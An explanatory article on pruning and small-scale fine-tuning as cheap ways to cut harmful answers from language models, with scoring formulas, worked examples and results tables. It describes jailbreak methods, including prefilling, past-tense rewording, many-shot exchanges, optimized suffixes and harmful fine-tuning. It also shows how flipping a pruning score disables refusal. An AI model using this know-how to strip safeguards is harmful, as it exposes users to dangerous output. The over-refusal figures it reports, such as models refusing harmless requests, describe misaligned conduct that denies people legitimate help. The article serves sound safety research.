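# Weight pruning and small-scale fine-tuning as low-cost ways to make language models safer

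## What pruning and small-scale fine-tuning change in a language model

Weight pruning and small-scale fine-tuning change a large language model after its developer has finished training it. A language model is a program that continues a text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its behaviour depends on billions of stored numbers called weights. Pruning sets chosen weights to zero. Small-scale fine-tuning resumes the training for minutes or hours on one to a few thousand examples. Engineers developed pruning to make neural networks smaller and faster, and fine-tuning to adapt a general model to a particular job. Researchers have since used both to reduce the harmful answers that a finished model still gives.

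Pruning requires direct access to a model's weights. Fine-tuning requires either that access or a service through which the developer trains the model on a customer's examples. Most published evidence therefore comes from open models with about 7 to 32 billion weights, which anyone can download. *LoRA Without Regret*, a research post from the AI company Thinking Machines, puts the leading models at more than a trillion weights. Results from the smaller models may not carry over to them.

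### Weight matrices in a transformer

Almost all current language models use the transformer, which *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers, called a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Meta's open model Llama 3 8B, on which both methods are often tested, has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024).

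Most of the computation inside a layer is multiplication by weight matrices. A weight matrix W is a grid of numbers that turns an input vector x into an output vector y, and each output is a weighted sum of all the inputs:

yᵢ = Wᵢ₁x₁ + Wᵢ₂x₂ + Wᵢ₃x₃ + …

The weight Wᵢⱼ determines how strongly input j affects output i. Setting it to zero removes that connection and leaves the rest of the matrix unchanged.

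Each layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part. Attention moves information between tokens. Three matrices turn each token's vector into a query, a key and a value. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) describes the query as representing the information sought at that position. The model compares each token's query with its own key and the keys of earlier tokens. The more closely a key matches the query, the more the corresponding value contributes to a weighted sum. A fourth matrix, the output matrix, turns the sum into an update to the token's vector. Several attention heads do this in parallel, each with its own slice of the matrices. Llama 3 8B has 32 heads in each layer, and each head's queries are 128 numbers long.

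The feed-forward part, or multi-layer perceptron (MLP), processes each token separately. In the original design, one matrix expands the token's vector, a simple function replaces negative values with zero, and a second matrix shrinks the vector back to its original length. The numbers in the expanded vector are the layer's neurons. Llama 3 8B has 14,336 neurons per layer and uses a variant with three matrices. Each of these matrices has 58.7 million weights, compared with 16.8 million in the query matrix. Roughly four fifths of a layer's weights are in the feed-forward part.

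A language model uses the same weight matrices to produce harmful and harmless answers. The standard design has no component dedicated to refusal, so any change to the weights can in principle affect both kinds of answer.

### How a model learns to refuse, and how refusal fails

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token of an enormous body of text. The Allen Institute for AI pretrained the 32-billion-weight version of Olmo 3, a fully open model, on 5.5 trillion tokens (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, *Olmo 3*, 2025). Pretraining rewards likely continuations, whether or not they are safe. Models learn to refuse mainly during alignment training, when the developer trains them to be helpful and to decline harmful requests.

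To make Llama 3 safer, Meta collected adversarial prompts, which try to draw out a harmful answer, and borderline prompts, which resemble them but deserve a helpful reply. It trained the model on suitable answers to both, mixed with ordinary helpful examples. It then applied direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses a better and a worse answer to the same prompt and makes the better one more probable relative to the worse. Meta found that the quality of the safety examples mattered more than their quantity, and that the 8-billion-weight model needed a larger share of safety data than the 70-billion-weight model to reach comparable safety. The second finding is one reason to be careful about reusing a training recipe on a model of a different size.

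Alignment training makes a model likely to refuse harmful requests but doesn't remove its ability to answer them. A jailbreak is an input or manipulation that gets a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse. Some jailbreaks need only a prompt. Meta's testers succeeded with role play, hypothetical framings and requests that escalated over several turns. *Recent Advances in Attack and Defense Approaches of Large Language Models* (Cui, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that simply puts harmful requests into the past tense. Other jailbreaks need more control over the model, such as prefilling, in which the attacker writes the first words of a compliant answer and lets the model continue.

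Fine-tuning can jailbreak a model. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples for less than $0.20. Afterward, the model's answers to harmful test requests received the worst possible harmfulness score 88.8% of the time, up from 1.8%. They inferred that the safety training of the time had changed the models only superficially.

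A safety change can therefore make the model refuse more reliably, or make it worse at composing a harmful answer once refusal has failed. Training on examples of refusal aims for the first effect. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) used pruning to aim for the second, and they tested their pruned models with refusal disabled to tell the two effects apart.

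### Pruning as a mask of zeros and ones

Pruning multiplies a weight matrix, entry by entry, by a mask M of the same shape that contains only zeros and ones:

W′ = M ⊙ W

A weight keeps its value where the mask has a one and becomes zero where the mask has a zero. The share of zeros is the sparsity. The simplest methods leave the surviving weights unchanged. *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes one such method, while the older method SparseGPT also adjusts the surviving weights to compensate for the missing ones.

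Pruning methods differ mostly in how they choose which weights to set to zero. They usually give each weight an importance score, which estimates how much the weight contributes to the model's output, and many compute it on a small set of texts called the calibration data. Compression pruning removes the weights that matter least overall, while targeted pruning removes those that contribute most to harmful answers and little to ordinary ones. Sun and colleagues set half of the weights in the pruned matrices to zero, whereas Orgad and colleagues removed between 0.0005% and 0.001% of all the weights in a model.

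A mask can also follow different patterns. Unstructured pruning may zero any individual weight. Structured pruning removes whole units, such as neurons or attention heads, which makes the matrices smaller, so the model runs faster on ordinary hardware. Scattered zeros do not save memory or time by themselves, because each zero takes as much memory as any other number and the processor still multiplies by it. N:M sparsity is a compromise that allows at most N non-zero weights in every M consecutive weights, a pattern that some Nvidia chips can use to speed up computation.

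The stricter 2:4 pattern lowers accuracy more than unstructured pruning does. The original LLaMA 7B averaged 60.0% on seven standard tasks before pruning. With half its weights removed by the method of Sun and colleagues, it averaged 54.2% when the sparsity was unstructured and 48.5% when it followed a 2:4 pattern. Someone who prunes only for safety doesn't need the speedup from the 2:4 pattern, so they can choose individual weights freely.

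### Supervised fine-tuning and LoRA

Supervised fine-tuning continues training on pairs of a prompt and a desired answer. For each pair, the training program computes a loss, −log p(answer | prompt), which is large when the model gives the desired answer a low probability. It then calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the loss, and moves the weights a short step in the direction that lowers it. The program repeats this over small batches of examples, and one pass through the whole set is an epoch. In safety work, the pairs consist of harmful requests with refusals or safe replies, often mixed with harmless requests and helpful answers. Even a few steps can change a model's behavior. On Llama-2-7b-Chat, another model that Qi and colleagues tested, the ten-example attack took only five steps and raised the harmfulness rate from 0.3% to 50%.

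Full fine-tuning updates every weight, and the program must keep several extra numbers in memory for each one. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, avoids most of that burden. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, froze the original matrix W₀ and added a product of two narrow matrices:

W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The user picks the rank r, which is a small number. The query matrix in Llama 3 8B is 4,096 by 4,096, so it has 16.8 million weights. At rank 8, B and A have 4,096 × 8 = 32,768 weights each, or 65,536 together, which is 0.4% of the original number. B starts at zero, so the model's behaviour is unchanged when training begins. After training, the user can add BA into W₀ permanently, and the model then runs as fast as before. For the 175-billion-weight GPT-3, LoRA cut the memory needed for training from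 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes.

Training fewer weights need not reduce what the model learns. Thinking Machines found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets, a range that includes a few thousand safety examples. The match depended on which matrices LoRA adapted. Hu and colleagues had adapted only the attention matrices, but Thinking Machines found that this worked less well than adapting the feed-forward matrices, even with about the same number of trained weights. The best learning rate for LoRA, which controls the size of each training step, was also about ten times higher than for full fine-tuning. These comparisons mostly used loss and mathematical accuracy, so they do not establish that LoRA and full fine-tuning affect refusal equally.

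The dimensions of Llama 3 8B give a sense of scale:

| Change to Llama 3 8B | Weights zeroed or trained |
|---|---|
| Removing one feed-forward neuron | 12,288 |
| Removing one attention head (its query and output slices) | about 1 million |
| Targeted pruning at 0.001% of all weights | about 80,000 |
| Compression pruning at 50% of the layer matrices | about 3.5 billion |
| Rank-8 LoRA on one 4,096 by 4,096 matrix | 65,536 |
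| Rank-8 LoRA on every layer matrix | about 21 million |
| Full fine-tuning | about 8 billion |

A pruning mask changes only the chosen entries of a weight matrix. Merging a LoRA shifts almost every entry by a small amount, even though the user trained few numbers, because the product BA generally has a non-zero value in every position. Fine-tuning can also teach a model a reply it has never given, whereas pruning only removes connections, so the pruned model has to rely on what it had already learned.

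### Attack success rate, over-refusal and utility

Attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that receive a harmful answer, with or without a jailbreak. Papers report similar measures under other names, such as violation rate, harmfulness rate or compliance rate, and the definitions vary. Qi and colleagues had GPT-4 grade each answer from 1 to 5 and counted only the 5s as harmful. A lower threshold would have given higher figures for the same answers.

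Over-refusal is the refusal of harmless requests, often because they resemble harmful ones. *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026) calls it false refusal and treats it as a failure that safety fine-tuning introduces. Utility is a model's performance on ordinary tasks. Researchers measure it with benchmarks in subjects such as mathematics, programming and general knowledge, or by having people or other models rate the answers.

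An attack success rate means little without the other two figures, because a model that refuses everything scores a perfect zero. In *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B was trained on data that included 256 safety examples with bare statements of refusal. It then complied with 3% of the harmful requests in one test set and 48% of the harmless but suspicious-looking requests in another. With 2,048 such examples, the figures were 1% and 16%, so the extra examples made the model barely safer and far less usable.

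Graders can also misjudge a damaged model's safety. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) trained small models on multiple-choice questions and found that some then answered safety questions with a single character. An automated judge marked many of these meaningless replies as unsafe.

### Three situations

A model that was never safe enough may be only pretrained, may follow instructions but lack explicit alignment training, as Mistral-7B-Instruct does, or may be aligned but still give way to common jailbreaks. Which of these a team starts from affects the choice of method. Orgad and colleagues could separate the weights behind harmful answers from those behind ordinary abilities mainly in aligned models. They found no such separation in Mistral-7B-Instruct once they had disabled refusal. A model with little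 refusal to build on is therefore a more natural candidate for training than for pruning.

Other models were adequately safe until someone fine-tuned them for a task, and even harmless data can cause this loss. In tests by Qi and colleagues, one epoch of fine-tuning on Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers, raised the harmfulness rate of Llama-2-7b-Chat from 0.3% to 16.1% and that of GPT-3.5 Turbo from 5.5% to 31.8%. Fine-tuning does not always leave a model less safe, however. Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned four open models of 1 to 8 billion weights for five epochs and found that safety generally fell in the first two epochs and then improved. Both 8-billion-weight models ended about as safe as they had started. It therefore makes sense to measure the loss before trying to repair it. The team often still has the original model, which helps because it can compare the two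 sets of weights.

In the remaining case, a team compresses a model to run it more cheaply, and any change in safety is a side effect. Ordinary benchmarks may not reveal that change. At 50% unstructured sparsity, LLaMA 65B averaged 66.7% on the seven tasks used by Sun and colleagues, down from 67.0% before pruning, but none of those tasks measured refusal. The team has reason to check safety because Cui and colleagues cite evidence that quantization, which compresses a model by storing each weight less precisely, lowers its resistance to jailbreaks.

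### What "low-cost" means

Low-cost here means minutes to hours on one or a few graphics processors (GPUs). *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that one epoch of supervised safety training on Qwen-3-8B took 1.12 hours on a single GPU, and the pruning method of Sun and colleagues needs a single pass over 128 text samples. By contrast, Ettinger and colleagues needed about nine days on a cluster of 1,024 GPUs for the full post-training of the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3. The supervised stage alone used 256 GPUs for 36 hours at each of four learning rates, or nearly 37,000 GPU-hours. Olmo 3 is a larger model and was trained to reason as well as to behave safely, so the comparison shows only the order of magnitude. These figures also leave out the work of writing good examples and testing the result, which can easily cost more than the computing when training takes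 an afternoon.

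## How to find the weights that support harmful answers

In targeted pruning, an engineer collects harmful and harmless examples and scores how much each weight matters for each set. The engineer then sets the weights that matter mainly for the harmful examples to zero, using tests on held-out examples to decide how many to remove.

Two methods from 2026 carry out these steps differently. Orgad and colleagues use gradients, which measure how a small change in each weight affects the loss. Si, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning Unsafe Tickets*, use only the size of the signals that pass through the model while it answers. Both methods draw on *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2024), which scored weights on answer tokens alone and excluded the generally useful ones, to locate the weights behind refusal rather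 than harmful answers.

### Collecting the calibration data

The harmful examples should be answers that the model itself produces. If the target model responds safely to a request that a public dataset marks as unsafe, the example gives no information about the weights that support harmful answers. Because an aligned model refuses most harmful requests, the engineer needs a way around its refusals.

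Orgad and colleagues disabled refusal in a copy of each model and had the copy answer requests from AdvBench, a public collection of harmful instructions. They used 412 of the resulting 512 request-answer pairs for scoring and kept 100 for tuning. Si and colleagues gave unsafe prompts to the unmodified model and had a separate safety classifier, Llama Guard 4, label the answers, with a list of refusal phrases as a second check. They then grouped the unsafe answers into 32 clusters by similarity, took representative examples, and did the same for the safe answers. Their main test model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, gave unsafe answers to 22.8% of test requests before pruning, so unsafe examples were easy to find. This method would produce too few unsafe examples from a model that almost always refuses.

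The two teams also used different examples of the behavior they wanted to preserve. Orgad and colleagues used 412 general examples from Alpaca, after removing safety-related prompts. That number worked better than 128, and larger samples brought no meaningful improvement. Si and colleagues used the model's own safe answers. The only prompts they name for this step are unsafe ones, so many of these answers were probably refusals, which do little to protect abilities like programming.

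Pruning can damage abilities that the calibration data do not cover. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) pruned weights that support factual sycophancy, a model's deference to a user's false beliefs. The pruned models largely kept their scores on standard benchmarks, but they also became less likely to accept corrections from reliable sources. The data used to choose the weights had not included such corrections.

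The choice of calibration text can also affect pruning for compression. According to *Rethinking Calibration for High-Sparsity LLM Pruning* (2026), the result can depend on as few as 128 to 256 texts, and averages over general benchmarks hide the differences. For models that reason at length before they answer, *Think Before You Prune* (2025) found that calibrating on the model's own reasoning preserved performance best on all but one benchmark. Compression removes far more weights than targeted pruning does, so the choice of text may matter less for a safety change. Including some of the model's own reasoning still makes sense when pruning a reasoning model.

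The format and length of the text used for scoring also matter. Orgad and colleagues got much better results when they computed scores on plain text, without the markers that normally separate the user's turn from the model's. They suspect that the markers caused weights that process the conversation format to score highly. Si and colleagues cut every answer to 50 tokens. After pruning, 2.17% of the model's answers were unsafe, compared with 5.33% when the cut was at 25 tokens and 3.83% at 100. They attribute this to short answers containing too little of the harmful behaviour and long ones adding off-topic text. The exact figures are uncertain, because what appears to be the same standard setting scored 1.67% in another of their comparisons.

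### The Wanda score

Wanda is the compression method of Sun and colleagues, and its name stands for "weights and activations". An activation is a number that passes through the network while it processes text. For the weight Wᵢⱼ, which connects input j to output i, the score is

Sᵢⱼ = |Wᵢⱼ| · ‖Xⱼ‖

Here ‖Xⱼ‖ is the norm of input j: the square root of the sum of its squared values over all calibration tokens.

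The Wanda score measures how much the output of one matrix would change if a single weight were set to zero. On any one token, removing Wᵢⱼ changes output i by Wᵢⱼxⱼ. Squaring that change and summing over all tokens gives Wᵢⱼ²‖Xⱼ‖², and the score is the square root of this sum.

The input norm is essential in language models because the inputs to their weights differ so much in size. In models above roughly 6 billion weights, a few inputs are about 100 times larger than typical ones, so a small weight on one of them can matter more than a large weight elsewhere. Pruning by weight size alone therefore damages these models badly.

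Wanda ignores correlations between inputs. Sun and colleagues showed that its score is a simplified form of SparseGPT's score, which accounts for these correlations but requires inverting a large matrix. Wanda needs only a forward pass, the ordinary computation a model performs when it processes text. In compression pruning, the engineer removes the lowest-scoring weights from each row of the weight matrix, so that every output loses the same share of its weights.

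For targeted pruning, Si and colleagues computed the norm only over answer tokens. A harmful request passes through the same matrices whether the model complies or refuses, so activations on the request reveal little about how the model produces a harmful answer.

### The signed SNIP score

A high Wanda score shows that a weight affects the output of its matrix, but not whether that effect makes a harmful answer more or less likely. The SNIP score can show this because it measures the weight's effect on the model's final loss. *SNIP* (Lee, Ajanthan and Torr, 2018) introduced the score to prune networks before training.

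They attached a switch c to every weight, so that the network uses cW instead of W. The weight is present when c = 1 and absent when c = 0. Measuring the exact effect of each switch would require a separate run of the network for every weight. Lee and colleagues instead took the derivative of the loss L with respect to c at c = 1, which by the chain rule is

∂L/∂c = W · ∂L/∂W

Removing the weight lowers c by 1, so the loss changes by approximately

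L(weight removed) − L(weight present) ≈ −W · ∇L

where ∇L stands for ∂L/∂W. One forward pass and one backward pass, the computation that produces the gradients, give this estimate for every weight at once.

Orgad and colleagues use the fine-tuning loss, which here is −log p(harmful answer | request). If W·∇L is negative, removing the weight raises this loss and makes the harmful answer less likely, so the weight supports that answer. A weight with a positive W·∇L suppresses the harmful answer and should stay. The original SNIP score ignores the sign by taking the absolute value, because Lee and colleagues wanted to keep every influential connection.

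The sign of the score is easy to get wrong, and a mistake makes the model less safe. Orgad and colleagues pruned the weights with the most positive scores to disable refusal for their tests. An engineer can check the sign before pruning the model by zeroing a few weights and confirming that the loss on harmful answers goes up.

The score is a first-order estimate. It is calculated as if the loss kept changing at its current slope while the weight goes to zero, so it can be wrong where the loss curves. It also treats each weight separately, although the effect of removing one weight can depend on which others have already been removed.

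### Selecting by set difference

Some weights that support harmful answers also support everything else the model writes. Orgad and colleagues therefore make two lists. One contains the top fraction q of weights by signed score on harmful answers, starting with the most negative. The other contains the top fraction p by absolute score on ordinary text. They prune the weights that are on the harmful list but not on the useful one:

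S(p, q) = top-q harmful − top-p useful

They use the absolute value for the useful list because they want to protect any weight with a large influence on ordinary text, in either direction, and because they consider the sign less reliable there. In their tests, this combination of signed and unsigned scores gave the best balance between safety and utility.

| Model | Harmful list (q) | Protected list (p) |
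|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.004% | 0.07% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 0.001% | 0.01% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 0.0007% | 0.007% |

The protected list is at least ten times as long as the harmful list in each model. Llama's harmful list covers 0.004% of its weights, but Orgad and colleagues removed no more than about 0.001% of any model's weights. Roughly three quarters of the weights on Llama's harmful list must therefore also have been on the protected list. Without subtracting the protected list, Orgad and colleagues would have deleted mostly weights the model needs for ordinary answers.

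### Selecting by the harmful-to-safe ratio

Si and colleagues combine their two Wanda scores by division:

ratio = S(unsafe answers) / (S(safe answers) + ε)

The constant ε is tiny and prevents division by zero. A ratio well above 1 means that a connection is much more active during unsafe answers than safe ones.

Both scores contain the factor |W|, which cancels in their ratio except where a weight is so small that ε matters. The ratio is then the input's norm on unsafe answers divided by its norm on safe answers. All the weights attached to the same input therefore get nearly the same ratio, so the method selects inputs more than individual weights. In the three Mistral models tested, the search described below removed weights only from the attention output matrices and the second feed-forward matrices. The inputs to the second feed-forward matrices are the layer's neurons, so the cuts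 there come close to removing whole neurons.

The paper's formula takes the norm over each token instead of each input feature. Read literally, it would give every weight in a matrix the same ratio. The calculation here therefore follows the original Wanda score, which Si and colleagues say they adopt.

### A worked example

This example has a single output with four weights, w₁ to w₄. The first three rows of the table and the gradients are invented inputs, and the other values are calculated from the formulas.

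| | w₁ | w₂ | w₃ | w₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.5 | −0.2 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Input norm on harmful text | 2 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Input norm on safe text | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Wanda score on harmful text | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Wanda score on safe text | 1.0 | 0.6 | 4.0 | 0.1 |
| Harmful-to-safe ratio | 1 | 2 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Gradient on the harmful answer | 0.2 | 1.5 | −0.1 | 0 |
| Signed score W·∇L | 0.1 | −0.3 | −0.1 | 0 |

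Compression pruning on safe text removes w₄, which has the lowest score on that text (0.1). This hardly changes the model's output on either kind of text. Targeted pruning by ratio removes w₂, whose input is twice as strong on harmful text as on safe text. Although w₂ is the second-smallest weight, it has the highest Wanda score on harmful text.

Pruning by the signed score also removes w₂, which raises the loss on the harmful answer by about 0.3 and so multiplies the answer's probability by e^−0.3, or about 0.74. Removing w₁ would lower the loss by about 0.1 and make the harmful answer more likely. Removing w₃ would have the opposite effect. Because w₁ and w₃ have the same Wanda score on harmful text, only the gradient distinguishes them.

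Set difference keeps w₃ from being pruned. If the harmful list holds two weights, they are w₂ and w₃, the two with negative scores. Suppose w₃ also ranks first on the useful list, as its Wanda score of 4.0 on safe text suggests. Removing the useful list's weights from the harmful list then leaves only w₂ to prune.

### Greedy and beam search

Orgad and colleagues compute their scores once and remove all the selected weights together. Si and colleagues remove weights in rounds, because every removal changes the activations in later layers and makes the old scores less accurate. Sun and colleagues deal with the same problem in a single pass by pruning one layer and feeding its new output to the next layer before scoring the next layer.

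Each round of Si and colleagues' method begins by ranking components, where a component is one weight matrix in one layer. Ratios from different components are not directly comparable, so the program converts each ratio to a z-score by subtracting the component's average and dividing by its standard deviation. It then adds up the top 10% of z-scores in each component. A high total means that some of the component's inputs are unusually active during unsafe answers.

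Greedy search prunes that top 10% from the highest-ranking component, recomputes the scores and repeats until 3% of the weights are gone. It is fast but may miss a better combination, since it never reconsiders a choice. Beam search keeps several alternatives open:

1. Take the five highest-ranking components and create five versions of the model, each with one of those components pruned.
2. Recompute the scores in every version and try its five best next cuts, which gives up to 25 new versions.
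3. Measure the loss of each version on held-out safe and unsafe answers.
4. Keep the five versions with the largest value of loss(unsafe) − loss(safe), and return to step 2 until the total reaches 3%.

The difference in step 4 is large when a model gives unsafe answers a low probability and safe answers a high one. Si and colleagues write the subtraction in the opposite order but still keep the highest values, which would select the least safe versions. Step 4 uses the order that matches their stated aim.

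Removing 3% in a single pass lowered the rated quality of Mistral-7B's ordinary answers from 8.07 to 2.70 out of 10, compared with 6.96 after greedy search and 7.13 after beam search. The single pass also spread its cuts evenly over all components, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the searches' advantage came from recomputing the scores and how much from choosing the right components.

The size of each cut also matters. Removing 10% of a component per round left 1.67% of answers unsafe, compared with 7.50% at 1% per round and 5.00% at 20%. These figures come from one model, so a team using a different model has reason to repeat the comparison.

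### Choosing how much to remove

Removing more weights usually suppresses more harmful answers but also damages more ordinary ones, so the number to remove has to be chosen by testing on data that wasn't used to score the weights. Orgad and colleagues tried different values of p and q and measured harmfulness on their 100 held-out requests with StrongREJECT, a classifier that scores answers from 0 (harmless or refused) to 1 (fully harmful). They tested under a jailbreak because an aligned model refuses most plain requests even before pruning, which would leave little harmfulness to measure.

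Among the settings that brought harmfulness below 0.1, the researchers chose the one with the highest accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. If no setting did, they chose the one with the lowest harmfulness among those that kept at least 90% of the model's original accuracy. For example, a model that started at 50% accuracy had to stay at 45% or above.

Si and colleagues fixed the total at 3% in advance and chose among the resulting models based on their unsafe answers and the ratings of their answers in ordinary conversations. Both teams used separate datasets for the final evaluation. TriviaQA is quick to run but tests only factual recall, and Orgad and colleagues' pruned models declined most at following instructions. A team that needs another ability should add a test of it to the selection rule.

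### Gradients and memory

The signed score needs a backward pass, which takes at least twice the memory of a forward pass, according to *Everybody Prune Now* (Kolawole, Dery and colleagues, 2024). At two bytes per weight, a 32-billion-weight model occupies about 64 gigabytes. Storing a gradient of the same precision for every weight brings the total to 128 gigabytes, more than one 80-gigabyte GPU can hold. Wanda scores don't need gradients, so they avoid this extra memory. Si and colleagues needed 18 gigabytes for Mistral-7B and 48 for Mistral-Small, which has about 23 billion weights. They also pruned a version of Mistral-7B compressed to 8 bits per weight.

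The forward-only method saves memory but can take longer because it runs in repeated rounds. On Mistral-7B, greedy search took about 7.6 minutes and beam search took 41 minutes. On Mistral-Small, beam search took more than four and a half hours.

Another way to avoid gradients is to remove parts of the model and measure the effect. Kolawole and colleagues switch off random groups of attention heads and neurons, record how performance changes, and use regression to estimate what each unit contributes. They developed this method for compression, where it outperformed several gradient-based methods. If performance were measured as loss on harmful answers, the same method could in principle indicate whether a unit supports or suppresses them, but it could not do this for individual weights.

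When a model fits in memory together with its gradients, the signed score is more informative because it estimates the effect on the harmful answer itself. The ratio is the practical option when memory is limited or the model is available only in compressed form.

### Why the methods remove such different amounts

Orgad and colleagues remove about 0.001% of a model's weights and Si and colleagues about 3%, or roughly 3,000 times as many.

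The signed score is more precise than the ratio, which explains part of the gap. It ranks individual weights by their estimated effect on the harmful answer, so a short list can contain many of the most influential ones. The ratio ranks inputs by activity, so zeroing the weights attached to a suspicious input removes weights that support the harmful answer along with weights that suppress it or hardly affect it. Reducing harmful answers by the same amount therefore takes many more deletions.

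The gap is wider because the two methods decide differently how many weights to remove. Orgad and colleagues searched for a setting that preserved utility, and they protected a long list of useful weights. Si and colleagues set their total beforehand and cut in blocks of 10% of a matrix. Cutting one block from a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix removes about 1.7 million weights, about twenty times as many as Orgad and colleagues' method removes from an entire 8-billion-weight model. Because the 3% was chosen in advance, it is not an estimate of how many weights support harmful answers.

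The two studies also used different models. Orgad and colleagues worked mainly with aligned Llama and Qwen models, where the weights behind harmful answers are easier to separate from the rest. Si and colleagues worked mainly with Mistral models, which refused less reliably. No published study compares the two methods on the same model with the same calibration data, so it is unknown how much each factor contributes.

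## What removing those weights does to harmful answers and to other abilities

Both pruning methods sharply reduced harmful answers in tests, and both made most models refuse more harmless requests. Orgad and colleagues also attacked pruned models whose refusal they had disabled, which shows whether a model can still compose a harmful answer. Si and colleagues relied on plain requests and attacks written into the prompt. In those tests, a model that refuses more often looks as safe as one that has lost the ability to answer.

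### Harmful answers before and after pruning

Orgad and colleagues ran their main tests on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and on the Qwen2.5 Instruct models with 14 and 32 billion weights. They took harmful requests from HEx-PHI, a separate collection, covering malware, physical harm, privacy violation, hate speech and adult content. They scored the answers from 0 to 1 with StrongREJECT, which considers how specific and relevant the information is as well as whether the model refused, so an answer that rambles without refusing scores low.

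The harshest of the main tests disabled refusal and also supplied the opening words of a compliant answer. Pruning lowered Llama's score under this attack from 0.67 to 0.35. The pruned Qwen models scored 0.13 (14 billion weights) and 0.46 (32 billion). Much of the harmful ability therefore remained in two of the three models.

Against the same attack, pruning worked much better on the AdvBench requests that the researchers had held back for tuning. It could cut Llama's score by 97% and the larger Qwen model's by 92%, while lowering accuracy on TriviaQA by at most ten percentage points. But those requests came from the same collection as the examples used to find the weights, and the percentages are the best results from a sweep of settings. The HEx-PHI scores are therefore a better guide to how a pruned model handles unfamiliar requests.

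Milder attacks produced lower scores even before pruning. Each cell below gives the StrongREJECT score before and after pruning. A dash marks a combination that Orgad and colleagues did not test because the attack failed on the unpruned model.

| Attack | Llama 8B | Qwen 14B | Qwen 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request in encoded text | – | 0.139 → 0.016 | 0.112 → 0.027 |
| Suffix found by optimization | 0.281 → 0.002 | – | – |
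| Translation plus a role-play instruction | 0.238 → 0.001 | 0.150 → 0.001 | 0.337 → 0.002 |
| 256 invented exchanges in which the assistant complies | 0.425 → 0.239 | 0.286 → 0.021 | 0.240 → 0.013 |
| Fine-tuning on harmless data | 0.300 → 0.036 | 0.204 → 0.083 | 0.224 → 0.153 |

Pruning gave Llama no protection when the prompt contained 16 of the invented exchanges. The pruned model scored 0.245 and the unpruned model 0.218. For the 32-billion-weight Qwen model, pruning protected least against harmless fine-tuning, where it lowered the score by only 32%.

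A pruned model often goes back to refusing even when an attacker has written the first words of a harmful answer for it. If refusal is also disabled, the model often repeats a single letter or a senseless sentence.

Si and colleagues measured the share of unsafe answers to HarmBench, a public benchmark of harmful requests. They identified unsafe answers with Llama Guard 4 and a list of refusal phrases, as they had for the calibration data. Pruning with beam search lowered the share for Mistral-7B-Instruct from 22.8% (95% confidence interval 18.0% to 27.8%) to 1.17% (0.33% to 2.33%). The seven remaining unsafe answers were all misinformation or disinformation.

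These figures depend heavily on one classifier, Llama Guard 4, which was used for both calibration and scoring. The method may therefore have partly removed whatever Llama Guard 4 happens to detect. The classifier finds 69% of unsafe content on Meta's own test set, and it agreed with GPT-5 mini on 84% of the answers in this evaluation. Its errors are unlikely to account for most of a fall this large, but they make the exact remaining rate uncertain.

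### Comparison with training and prompting

Si and colleagues compared pruning with three other ways to make Mistral-7B safer. They trained one version with DPO on a public set of safety preferences. They trained another with circuit breakers, a LoRA-based method that redirects harmful requests toward meaningless output. The third method was a 775-token prompt with instructions to put safety before helpfulness and two worked examples.

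| Measure on Mistral-7B | Unchanged | DPO | Circuit breakers | Safety prompt | Beam-search pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers to plain requests | 22.8% | 17.0% | 0% | 0% | 1.17% |
| Over-refusal | 22.7% | 23.7% | 100% | 59.7% | 46.0% |
| Rated utility (1 to 10) | 8.07 | 7.95 | 8.16 | 7.33 | 7.13 |
| Attack success: optimized suffix | 53.2% | – | 14.0% | 0% | 17.5% |
| Attack success: prompts evolved by mutation | 45.7% | – | 0% | 2.0% | 0.67% |
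| Attack success: rewriting by a language model | 54.0% | – | 55.7% | 8.3% | 21.8% |
| Attack success: rewriting with a tree search | 51.2% | – | 6.7% | 4.3% | 13.5% |

Pruning scored better than the safety prompt only on over-refusal (refusing harmless requests) and on the evolved prompts. With the safety prompt, the model gave no unsafe answers to plain requests, kept slightly higher utility and resisted the other three attacks better. However, the prompt raised processing time per query from 35.0 to 81.4 milliseconds, while the pruned model took 34.9. Pruning's advantage on over-refusal was larger in the bigger Mistral models. On Mistral-Small, over-refusal was 61.3% with the prompt and 24.3% with pruning. Anyone who downloads a model can also leave out the prompt, whereas pruning changes the model's weights.

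The comparison with the two training methods is less informative. Circuit breakers eliminated unsafe answers on Mistral-7B but made it fail on every harmless request in the over-refusal test. They had almost no effect on the two larger Mistral models, which gave unsafe answers 24.3% and 17.2% of the time, compared with 24.2% and 15.8% for the unchanged models. These uneven results may reflect the particular training runs more than the method. The DPO version was trained with LoRA for a single epoch at a low learning rate, so longer training or a higher learning rate might have reduced unsafe answers further.

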